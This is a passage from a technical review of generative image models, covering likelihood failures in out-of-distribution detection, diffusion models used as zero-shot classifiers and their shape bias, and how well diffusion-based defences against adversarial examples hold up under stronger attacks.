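| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

Each correction fixed the failure on MNIST but lost almost all ability to detect some kind of unfamiliar image that plain likelihood had detected perfectly or almost perfectly. We would expect this if every correction assumes something about what unfamiliar images will be like.

Researchers are still trying to repair flows. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, compares each input with a stored bank of familiar images and perturbs the input more strongly the less it resembles them. Familiar images then receive higher likelihoods than unfamiliar ones, as expected. This happens even when the flow receives only noise in place of the image, which suggests that the detection comes mostly from the comparison with the bank.

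### Reconstruction error from diffusion models

Diffusion models can be used to score how unfamiliar an image is without computing a likelihood. A detector adds noise to the image, uses the model to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. A model trained on faces should be bad at restoring a house number.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show why this can fail even with an ideal denoiser for the training data. On average,

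error on unfamiliar images − error on familiar images = (U − F) + M

U is the lowest error any denoiser could achieve on the unfamiliar images, and F is the same for the familiar ones. M, which is never negative, is the extra error from using a denoiser made for familiar images on unfamiliar ones. If the unfamiliar images are easy enough to denoise, U is below F by more than M, and their error is lower than that of the familiar images. Simple images therefore cause much the same problem for denoising error as they do for likelihood.

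Javid and colleagues therefore add a measure of how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the input. Across 12 pairs of datasets, their method, DUO, reached an average AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.838 for the best earlier method, 0.817 for the reconstruction method DDPM-OOD, and 0.584 for diffusion likelihood. However, DUO scored only 0.544 when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data and faces were the unfamiliar data.

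GEPC, the method that Rouzoumka and colleagues introduced in February 2026, flips, rotates or shifts a noised image and checks whether the denoiser's output changes to match. The score is based on

‖T⁻¹ s(T x_t) − s(x_t)‖²

where x_t is the noised image, T the transformation and s the denoiser's estimate of the direction in which the density rises. The residual should be small on familiar images if the model has learned their symmetries. Using one diffusion model trained on CelebA for every test, GEPC averaged 0.908 over nine pairs, slightly behind two older methods at 0.918 and 0.928. It separated CelebA perfectly from the other datasets but scored 0.554 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

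These averages depend heavily on the set-up. In Javid and colleagues' comparison, GEPC averaged 0.784. *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) tested all methods with the same diffusion models and matched noise levels. There, GEPC averaged 0.616 with one model and 0.774 with the other, and DDPM-OOD fell to about 0.55. A simple detector that used features inside the diffusion network rather than its output reached 0.887 and 0.916.

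### Diffusion detectors against discriminative features

None of those comparisons included detectors built on a classifier. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) compares both kinds on the same benchmarks, taking its pixel-based diffusion results from earlier papers. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Textures | Faces |
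|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 0.916 | 0.885 | 0.899 | 0.856 |
| Distance in the classifier's features | 0.957 | 0.830 | 0.957 | 0.772 |
| Nearest neighbours in DINOv2 features | 0.978 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pixel diffusion, filling in hidden squares (LMD) | 0.992 | 0.607 | not given | 0.834 |
| Pixel diffusion, denoiser's uncertainty (EigenScore) | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.756 | 0.873 |
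| Bhuyan's diffusion models on encoder features | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The fairest comparison is between the pixel-based diffusion methods and the ResNet-50 classifier trained on CIFAR-10 in the top two rows. Neither kind did better on every dataset. LMD was best on house numbers but far behind on CIFAR-100, where EigenScore roughly equalled the classifier's confidence.

DINOv2 learned from a much larger collection of images, which gives it an advantage over any model that has seen only CIFAR-10. It also trained without labels, so its success is not evidence for discriminative training in the strict sense. Bhuyan's detector fits diffusion models to the features of DINOv2 and two other encoders, and flags an image if any of these models gives it a low probability. Measuring the distance to the nearest training images in DINOv2's features worked better on SVHN and CIFAR-100, so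 the features seem to matter more than the density model. On CIFAR-10 images with added damage, Bhuyan's detector scored 0.963 and the distance measure 0.867, possibly because one of the other encoders is more sensitive to damage.

Detectors based on classifiers can also fail badly. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, distance in the classifier's features had an AUROC of 0.282 on faces, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its features could identify dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537, because the task had not required the network to learn what separates a dog from a cat.

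### Background statistics as a shortcut

A classifier of this kind misses unfamiliar objects because it learned too little about the input. Likelihood fails for almost the opposite reason, because it covers the whole input, and the background and fine detail outweigh the object. Background statistics are a shortcut here only in a loose sense, since a shortcut strictly means a feature that predicts the label in training, and a likelihood detector trains without any label for "unfamiliar".

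In practice the pattern is very similar to shortcut learning. Image complexity separates random noise from CIFAR-10 perfectly, so a developer who tested only on noise would conclude that likelihood works. But the same cue gives unfamiliar images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. The experiments with greyed photographs and averaged noise resemble the usual test for a shortcut, since they change the cue while holding other things fixed, and the score changes with it.

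The cause is different, though. Training led the Waterbirds network to use the background when it could have used the bird. A likelihood depends on the whole image by definition, so more data or a better fit need not reduce the background's weight.

The newer diffusion detectors may still depend on similar cues. LMD scored 0.992 on SVHN but 0.607 on CIFAR-100, as one would expect from a detector that responds more to a picture's general look than to what it shows. Overlap between CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 classes, such as trucks, makes a perfect score unrealistic but can account for only a small part of LMD's low score, because nearest neighbours in DINOv2's features reached 0.976 on the same pair of datasets.

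## Text-to-image models used as classifiers

A diffusion model's denoising error can also be used to compare labels, and in 2023 two groups did this with text-to-image models. The resulting classifiers recognised photographs about as well as some discriminative models, and they relied on an object's shape far more than on its texture, as people do. This could be evidence that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts, but the generative objective might not be the cause. The models had also learned from vast collections of captioned images, and adding noise to a picture hides its texture.

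### Classifying by denoising

In training, a text-to-image diffusion model receives a noised image with its caption and learns to predict the noise. A caption that fits the image should make this easier. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, and Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, separately turned such models into classifiers without training them further. To label an image x, the method takes these steps:

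1. Turn each label into a description c, such as "a photo of a dog".
2. Draw a noise level t and random noise ε, and mix the noise into the image: x_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε. The number ᾱ_t is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is almost nothing else.
3. Have the network predict the noise once with each description, and record the squared errors.
4. Repeat with other noise levels and other random noise, and average the errors for each description.
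5. Choose the label with the lowest average error.

The average error stands in for the likelihood:

log p(x|c) ≈ −E[‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖²] + constant

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction, and E averages over noise levels and random noise. The minus sign means a lower error counts as a higher likelihood.

The exact lower bound on the log-likelihood also multiplies the error at each noise level by a weight, which is largest when there is little noise and only fine detail is missing. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues left these weights out, which raised the accuracy of a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet from 74.0% to 79.1%. This fits the results for flows, where most of the likelihood came from detail unrelated to the label.

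The error varies much more with the random noise than with the description, so comparing labels fairly could take a very large number of noise samples. Both groups therefore tested every description on the same noised images and compared the errors. This made Clark and Jaini's method about 100 times more efficient, and dropping unlikely labels early made it another eight to ten times more efficient.

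Classifying an image this way still takes a lot of computation. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues ran the network 50 times per label, kept the best five labels and ran each of those another 450 times, for a total of 10 × 50 + 5 × 450 = 2,750 runs per image. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, four rounds of elimination took 100,000 runs per image, or about 1,000 seconds on one graphics card. Without elimination, 1,000 runs per label would have taken a million runs.

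A discriminative model can shorten the search by first narrowing the list of labels. When CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, picked the 20 most likely labels, the time per ImageNet picture fell to 150 seconds and accuracy rose from 61.4% to 62.6%. Yuille and Kersten had proposed much the same way of combining discriminative and generative models.

### Zero-shot accuracy

A zero-shot classifier has not been trained on labelled images from the dataset it is tested on. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, an openly available model that adds noise to a compressed code of the image rather than to its pixels. They compared it with two versions of CLIP. ObjectNet, in the last column, contains images of everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places.

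| Model | CIFAR-10 | Aircraft types | Pet breeds | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 88.5% | 26.4% | 87.3% | 61.4% | 43.4% |
| CLIP, smaller version (ResNet-50) | 75.6% | 19.3% | 85.4% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| OpenCLIP, larger version (ViT-H/14) | 97.3% | 42.3% | 94.6% | 76.8% | 69.2% |

In "Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier", Stable Diffusion was more accurate than CLIP ResNet-50 on seven of eight datasets. The paper calls it competitive with the larger OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, but it was less accurate than that model on all eight, and by 15 percentage points on ImageNet.

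Clark and Jaini also tested the 64×64-pixel version of Imagen, a Google model that works directly on pixels. It reached 96.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.7% for a large CLIP model. On ImageNet it reached 62.7%, almost the same as CLIP on images reduced to 64×64 pixels (63.4%) but well below CLIP at full resolution (75.1%). On house numbers, Imagen reached 62.7% against CLIP's 21.5%, probably because it had learned to generate written text well. Stable Diffusion, which was trained on high-resolution images, reached only 13.4% on house numbers, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 61.9% to 34.6% when the researchers shrank the images to 64×64 pixels.

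### Shape bias

To find out whether a model relies on shape or texture, Geirhos and others had earlier made a set of "cue-conflict" images, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The shape bias of a model is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If an image has the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant, "cat" counts as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer. The shape bias calculation excludes all other answers, so a model can have a high shape bias and still get many images wrong.

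Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, measured a shape bias of 99% for Imagen. People average 96%. The researchers also tested the models on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added blur or noise, and compared the results with 85,120 answers from 90 people. The table's last column shows whether a model and a person tend to get the same images wrong. The measure is Cohen's kappa:

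κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Agreement with human errors (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti (autoregressive text-to-image model) | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one description per label | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 descriptions per label | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
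| ViT-22B (discriminative, 4 billion images) | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 (discriminative, ImageNet) | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

Imagen and Stable Diffusion came close to human accuracy on the altered images, but ViT-22B was more accurate than either. Of the models tested, Imagen made the most human-like errors, but two people's errors agree more closely, at about 0.39. All three generative classifiers were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects and struggled to generate them on request.

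Clark and Jaini had reported a different measure, the share of all cue-conflict images that a model labels by shape. It was 84.4% for Imagen, 72.5% for Stable Diffusion, 68.7% for ViT-22B and 51.6% for CLIP. Imagen also had a shape bias of 99%, which suggests that it labeled about 1% of the images by texture and gave about 15% a label that matched neither shape nor texture.

Jaini and colleagues also tried four pictures that people can see in more than one way. They had Imagen, Stable Diffusion and a third model, Muse, reconstruct the well-known rabbit-duck drawing as each animal. The models put each animal where people see it. This is weaker evidence than the rest, since there were only four pictures and the prompt named the animal.

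Shape bias is an imperfect measure. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) points out that in some cue-conflict images the supposed texture includes recognisable outlines of the object it was taken from. A model that gives the "texture" answer for such an image may be responding to shape.

The CLIP rows also show that a higher shape bias does not always come with better generalisation. When CLIP used 80 descriptions per label instead of one, its shape bias fell from 80% to 57%, but its accuracy on altered images rose from 55% to 71%.

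### Captions, noise or the generative objective

Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise caused much of the shape bias. Texture is mostly fine detail, which noise hides well before it hides an object's outline. Across 60 models, shape bias correlated with accuracy on blurred images (r = 0.59). To test whether noise increases shape bias, they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with the kind of noise used in diffusion training. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57% on clean test images, and to 78% when they added noise to the test images too.

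Noise therefore closed 57 points of the 78-point gap in shape bias between an ordinary discriminative network and Imagen, without generative training. But with noise at test time, the network's accuracy on altered images fell from 56% to 43%, and its agreement with human errors fell from 0.21 to 0.18. The comparison is a little unfair, because a diffusion classifier averages over many noised copies of an image and the ResNet-50 probably saw only one. Even so, noise seems to explain the shape bias better than the accuracy.

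Parti is an exception to the noise explanation, since it predicts an image piece by piece without adding noise and still scored 92%. But like Imagen and Stable Diffusion, it learned from captioned images. Training on captions may well increase shape bias, and CLIP, a discriminative model trained on them, had a high shape bias of 80%. Jaini and colleagues also tested CapPa, a pair of models trained to write captions for 9 billion images. Both were more shape-biased than most discriminative models, though less so than the text-to-image models. A captioning model learns the probability of the text given the image, which is the discriminative direction, so its shape bias cannot come from learning to model images.

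*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that newer vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, are also more shape-biased than the image encoders they are built on. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that asking these models for the shape or the texture shifts the bias with little effect on accuracy, but does not fundamentally change which cue they rely on.

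The best way to isolate the objective is to change it and keep everything else the same. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, did this with the Joint Energy Model, the hybrid that Golan and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10. They trained eleven versions with the same architecture and data, each maximising

α log p(x) + (1 − α) log p(y|x)

after rescaling the first term so that both had a similar influence on training. At α = 0 the model is purely discriminative, and at α = 1 it is purely generative. Shape bias rose steadily with α, to almost 70% in the best hybrids, although these models had no captions to learn from. The purely generative version had never learned the labels, so the researchers left it out of part of this analysis.

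This is good evidence that generative training increases shape bias. But the hybrids still classify with p(y|x), like any discriminative network, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing labels by p(x|y) is better. Their shape bias is also lower than the 78% that a ResNet-50 reached with noise alone.

Chang Ortega and colleagues compared the models with people on six kinds of task, and a hybrid came closest to human behaviour on each. An earlier study had found a generative model better than a discriminative one at one of these tasks, judging how glossy a surface looks, but the two models had different architectures. When both used the same architecture, the purely discriminative version beat the purely generative one. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment by Max Wolff and others, who reproduced part of the apparent advantage of generative models by blurring a discriminative model's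 inputs.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) separates the effect of noise from that of the training objective in another way, by training the same network on the same noised images to predict labels instead of noise. Using this network's features to guide another classifier's adversarial training made that classifier less robust and more sensitive to fine detail. Features from the diffusion model made the classifier less sensitive overall. The generative objective therefore taught the network something that noise alone did not, at least for resisting attacks.

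Captions and noise can each bring a discriminative model close to a human-like shape bias, so the 99% is weak evidence about the effect of the generative objective by itself. Training both kinds of classifier from scratch on the same images removes the difference in pretraining. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues began this comparison with a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet. It scored 30.2% on ImageNet-A, compared with 20.8% for the best discriminative model they tried, but it showed no such advantage on two other shifted datasets. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, which may have favoured a model that makes different mistakes.

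### Backgrounds and large objects

Another possible shortcut is the background. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 2 on photographs of 20 kinds of object with altered backgrounds. They compared it with the version of OpenCLIP with the same text encoder, so differences in how the models encode the labels should not affect the result.

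| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Generated to suit the object's class | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Altered to clash in colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Altered to clash in texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

Clashing backgrounds lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 15 to 19 points and OpenCLIP's by 5 to 8. Removing the background lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 10 points and barely changed OpenCLIP's. A generative classifier can therefore have a human-like shape bias and still depend more on the background than a discriminative model does. The two models differ in training data as well as objective, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective either.

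Fathi and colleagues attribute the problem to the scoring rule, which adds up the error over the whole picture and so gives large regions the most influence. Their error maps show more error in the background than on the object at every noise level. The maps alone are weak evidence, because background error that is the same under every description cancels out when the descriptions are compared. Background error affects the classification only if it changes with the description, as it would if "ship" made water easier to predict. The drops in accuracy suggest that this happens often.

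A test with several objects in each picture supports their explanation. Each classifier had to choose between the correct caption and one that named a wrong object. When the wrong name replaced the largest object, which the caption mentioned first, the diffusion classifier was right 95% of the time and OpenCLIP almost always. When it replaced a smaller object and the largest came last in the caption, accuracy fell to 59% for the diffusion classifier and 77% for OpenCLIP. Further analysis suggested that object size, rather than word order, caused the drop. ABS, which weighted all pixels equally, had a similar weakness.

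### Objects, attributes and unfamiliar styles

Text-to-image models can draw unusual combinations of objects and properties, so researchers hoped they would also be good at recognising which property belongs to which object. Winoground tests this with pairs of captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "a mug in some grass" and "some grass in a mug". A model gets credit for a pair only if it matches both captions to the right pictures. In tests by Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, Stable Diffusion scored 38.5% and OpenCLIP scored 33.0%. Guessing would score 25%, and people score 89.5%.

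Clark and Jaini used computer-generated scenes with two simple objects. Given the shapes and colours of both, Imagen always chose the right description, while CLIP was right 54% of the time, close to chance. Given only one object's shape and asked for its colour, or the reverse, Imagen was right 66% to 73% of the time. It often chose the colour of the larger object, perhaps because knowing the colour of a large area helps most with denoising. On similar questions about size and position, it did little better than guessing.

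This early advantage over CLIP did not hold across a wider range of tests. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Stable Diffusion with five CLIP models on 33 tasks. The diffusion classifiers did well at judging positions and roughly matched CLIP on complex attributes, but were worse than CLIP at recognising and counting objects. Stable Diffusion 3, the best of the three at generating complex scenes, averaged 39% as a classifier, compared with 43% for the earlier versions.

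To find out why, Jeong and colleagues had three versions of Stable Diffusion classify pictures generated by themselves and by each other. The versions that were better at generating pictures were also better at classifying their own. All three were less accurate on pictures from the other versions. Stable Diffusion 3's accuracy fell by up to 38 points on scenes with two objects, and on some tasks with pictures from Stable Diffusion 2, it was zero at more than half of the noise levels. The objects and descriptions were of the same kind, so the style of the images probably caused much of the drop.

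Reweighting the noise levels using 5% of a dataset's labelled examples recovered much of the lost accuracy. On one task of matching attributes to objects, Stable Diffusion 3 reached 98%, compared with a baseline of 63%. Earlier versions gained little. The newer model therefore already had the information it needed, but averaging all noise levels equally had hidden it. However, a classifier tuned this way is no longer zero-shot, and a user who doesn't know what kind of images to expect can't choose the weights in advance.

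The random noise can also affect the answer. Using the same noise for every label makes the comparison fairer, but a particular draw can still favour the wrong label. *Noise Matters* (2025) reports that this makes predictions unstable, and proposes learning a more reliable noise pattern from a few labelled examples. Averaging over more draws should help too. Clark and Jaini, who allowed up to 2,000 draws per label, found that accuracy varied by less than one percentage point between random seeds. The instability is probably worst when someone uses only a few draws to save computation.

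## Diffusion models as a defence against adversarial examples

Under the same attack limits on CIFAR-10, a diffusion classifier from 2021 misclassified every image, while one from 2023 kept about 76% accuracy, more than the best adversarially trained network of the time. Part of the difference probably comes from how the two compute their scores. But the 2023 classifier's designers ran the tests themselves, and a related defence lost much of its reported robustness when other researchers attacked it.

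### A good likelihood without robustness

Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, used a diffusion model that adds noise continuously instead of in steps. Without the random part of the process, each image x follows a fixed, reversible path to a point x_T in pure noise. The model can therefore give a likelihood in much the same way as a normalizing flow:

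log p(x|y) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫ ∇·f(x_t, t, y) dt

Here p_T is a bell curve, and f is the direction in which the network moves the image at noise level t, given the label y. The integral adds up how much this movement stretches or squeezes the space around the image. All ten classes share one network, because training a separate network for each class, as in ABS, was unstable and led to overfitting.

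The model classified 95.04% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, almost as many as a standard discriminative network (95.42%), and needed only 3.11 bits per dimension. Fetaya and colleagues' best flow had reached 84.0% at 3.53 bits, and only after they changed the training to favour the label. Zimmermann and colleagues trained for likelihood alone, so the label's tiny share of the likelihood doesn't prevent a good enough model from learning it.

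The researchers attacked the model with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves an image in the direction that most increases the model's error, then pulls it back within a set distance of the original. Accuracy fell to zero under both limits they used, 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm. They tested only 216 images because one forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes.

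The score-based model correctly gave blends of two photographs a lower likelihood than the photographs themselves, but it was still easy to fool. This rules out one explanation for the weakness of earlier models, which is that they gave such blends a high likelihood, as the flow of Fetaya and colleagues did. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that their score-based model lacked two advantages of ABS: images on which pixel distance is meaningful, and a short code. Their model's code has as many numbers as the image.

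### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, introduced the Robust Diffusion Classifier, which works in two steps:

1. Starting from the input x, it searches for a nearby image x̂ that the diffusion model finds more likely. It takes five gradient steps, each at a randomly chosen noise level, to reduce the model's denoising error without any label. No colour value may change by more than 8/255.
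2. It classifies x̂ by denoising error, as the text-to-image classifiers do.

Written out, the first step looks for

min over x̂ of E[w_t ‖ε_θ(x̂_t, t) − ε‖²], with ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ 8/255

where w_t is the weight given to noise level t. If the allowed change is too small, the image stays where the attacker put it. If it is too large, the image may drift into another class.

The table gives the designers' results on 512 test images. The attack in the last column shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness.

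| Model | No attack | L-infinity of 8/255 | L2 of 0.5 | Shifted pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based classifier (2021) | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training against L-infinity | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial training against L2 | 95.9% | 53.3% | 84.8% | 5.1% |
| First step, then an ordinary classifier | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Second step alone | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
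| Both steps | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |

The full system scores 75.67% under L-infinity perturbations, 4.77 points above the best adversarially trained network, or about 24 images out of 512. Its lead under shifted pixels looks much larger but is weaker evidence than the other results, because that attack did not fool the second step on a single image and may be badly suited to the model.

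The second step differs from the 2021 classifier mainly because it averages over random noise, while the 2021 classifier followed one fixed path for each label. Averaging smooths the score, so a small change to the image has less effect on it. This may be why the second step alone kept 35.9% accuracy under L-infinity attack while the 2021 classifier kept none, although the underlying networks also differ.

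Adding the first step raised robust accuracy to 75.7%. But an ordinary discriminative classifier reached 71.7% with the same step. Much of the robustness may therefore not require a generative classifier. The ordinary classifier's result depended heavily on randomness. When Chen, Dong and colleagues averaged each gradient step over all the noise levels instead of choosing one at random, its robust accuracy fell to 2.3%, while the diffusion classifier's fell only to 73.2%. They argue that the randomness smooths the system's decisions rather than merely confusing the attack, because they had accounted for it by averaging the attack's gradients over 100 random draws.

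Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of the training objective. To save computation, they changed the network so that it predicted the noise for all ten labels at once. When they trained this network to get the labels right, it classified 82.5% of the test images correctly but none under attack. When they instead trained it to copy the noise predictions of an ordinary diffusion model, it became the robust classifier in the last row of the table. Learning to denoise therefore probably contributed to the robustness.

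The paper also reports that an ideal diffusion classifier, one that fits both the training and test images perfectly, keeps 100% accuracy under attack. Such a model in effect compares each input with stored, labelled copies of the test images, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how a real model would handle new images.

The main doubt about the 75.67% is whether the attack was strong enough. The first step is a series of gradient steps, so an exact attack on the whole system needs second derivatives and a lot of memory. Chen, Dong and colleagues could run one only on a version with a single gradient step instead of five. It reduced accuracy to 69.5%, compared with 69.9% for an approximate attack that treats the first step as if it left the image unchanged. They concluded that the approximate attack was good enough for the full system too, but the approximation could well get worse over five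 steps. Another of their attacks, which also tried to make the adversarial image look likely to the diffusion model, was slightly weaker, leaving accuracy at 77.5%.

### What the certified version guarantees

A mathematical guarantee removes this kind of doubt for the perturbations it covers. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* that averaging over noise limits how quickly a diffusion classifier's probabilities can change with its input. On its own, this limit guaranteed robustness within an average L2 radius of only 0.156 and could never guarantee a radius above 0.39.

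To get larger radii, they used randomized smoothing, which works with any classifier. It adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes a vote. If the winning label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, for example, R is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.32. The two probabilities have to be estimates from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence but not with certainty.

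Most classifiers do badly on the noisy copies unless they have trained on such images. Diffusion models are already trained to remove noise, so the researchers derived a version of the denoising score for images that are noisy from the start. The table gives the percentage of 512 CIFAR-10 images for which each method guaranteed the correct label. DensePure, the best earlier method in their comparison, removes the noise with a diffusion model and then uses a discriminative classifier.

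| L2 radius | Certified diffusion classifier | DensePure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 64.6% |
| 0.75 | 54.5% | 50.4% |
| 1.0 | 38.2% | 37.4% |

DensePure's discriminative classifier had also learned from extra images, so the comparison favours the generative approach. But the guarantees don't confirm the 75.67%. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 moves an image by an L2 distance of 1.74, well beyond the largest radius in the table. And the guarantees apply to a different system, which adds smoothing and omits the search for a more likely image.

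One image requires 100 million runs of the network (10,000 noisy copies × 1,000 noise levels × 10 labels), although the paper's own count is a billion. Chen, Dong and colleagues also reduced the computation with much the same computational shortcuts as the text-to-image classifiers use.

### DiffPure and its shrinking scores

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) revived the approach of PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, which repair an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Its method, DiffPure, adds enough noise to drown out an adversarial perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. In the original tests, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% under L-infinity perturbations of 8/255, and the paper reported gains of up to 5.44 points over adversarial training.

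Those tests had estimated the gradient through the long chain of denoising steps instead of computing it exactly. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) recommended using the full gradient and averaging it over many random draws, which lowered the accuracy to 46.84%. Two other teams got similar results, 45.83% in *ADBM* (2024) and 44.53% from Chen, Dong and colleagues. In their tests, enough of the perturbation remained after denoising to fool the discriminative classifier, but the diffusion model did not produce a picture of another class.

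Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, studied how much of the remaining robustness was due to randomness. A standard attack left their version of the defence with 71.9% accuracy, and averaging the gradients reduced this to 59.3%. When they fixed the noise, so that the attack and the defence used the same random numbers, accuracy fell to 23.7%. Another study they cite got 16.8% with fixed noise. On ImageNet, with a smaller perturbation limit, fixing the noise reduced accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%.

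They also found that purification moves images further from the originals, increasing the average L2 distance from the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64. But with the noise fixed, it shrank a cloud of similar images from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. This compression makes a perturbation less likely to push the image across the classifier's decision boundary. Across versions of the method, the amount of compression correlated closely with the robustness that remained with fixed noise. DiffPure therefore gives some protection, though much less than its designers reported.

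Whether 45% or 24% is the better estimate depends on the attacker. The higher figure is more appropriate for someone who gets one attempt and can't predict the noise, because they face the randomized system. But an attacker who can try again has a large advantage. If an adversarial image works on half of the random draws, it has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

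### Why these defences are easy to overrate

In a randomized defence, the gradient points in a different direction on each run. Yuezhang and Wei found that the noise affected DiffPure's output about 170 times as much as small changes to the input did. The best perturbations for two draws of noise had a correlation of only 0.08. An attack averaged over many draws had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best perturbation for a particular draw, so it was still far from the strongest attack on any single run.

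A different problem is that tracing the gradient back through dozens of denoising steps requires the attacker to store or recompute the intermediate results of every step. Testers therefore often approximate the gradient, or use fewer attack steps and fewer images. Approximations and short attacks can only make the defence look better than it is. A small sample can err in either direction, so a narrow lead is hard to trust.

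*RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers maintained by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, accepts only models that classify without randomness or an optimization loop, except for defences with provable guarantees. The Robust Diffusion Classifier uses both, so its 75.67% robust accuracy can't appear in the main ranking. No independent team appears to have published an adaptive attack on it. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, from February 2026, lists adversarial robustness among the advantages of diffusion classifiers, but cites the designers' own paper for this.

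### Diffusion models as suppliers of training data

As of May 2026, the top-ranked network on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 had 73.71% accuracy under L-infinity perturbations of 8/255 and 93.68% without an attack. The second-ranked network had 73.10% under the same perturbations. Both networks are discriminative, and their accuracy under attack is slightly below that reported for the Robust Diffusion Classifier, but it was measured with a standard set of attacks on models that are easier to test. They also run much faster. In tests by Chen, Dong and colleagues, an adversarially trained network took about 0.01 seconds per image, and the Robust Diffusion Classifier took 1.43 seconds.

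Diffusion models contributed to this success by generating much of the training data. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in robustness guarantees, the leading CIFAR-10 network trained on 300 million generated images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Robust accuracy is expected to level off at around 90%, and according to a projection cited in the survey, reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many. Generated images also help discriminative networks with guarantees, in some cases raising their certified accuracy by up to eight points. *LipNeXt* (2026) used them when certified accuracy began to fall as its networks grew larger.

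Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, trained small classifiers on features from a diffusion model trained without labels. The best classifier kept 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, without adversarial training. But it kept only 44% under APGD, one of the attacks that AutoAttack normally includes, so the 56% is probably too high. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports that the robustness of these classifiers drops substantially when the attack averages over the random noise. In its own tests with fixed noise, diffusion features were more robust than ordinary ones to very small perturbations, but not competitive with adversarial training. Using the features to guide adversarial training worked better and improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet,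 even when the training data also included generated images.

### Adversarial robustness and shortcuts

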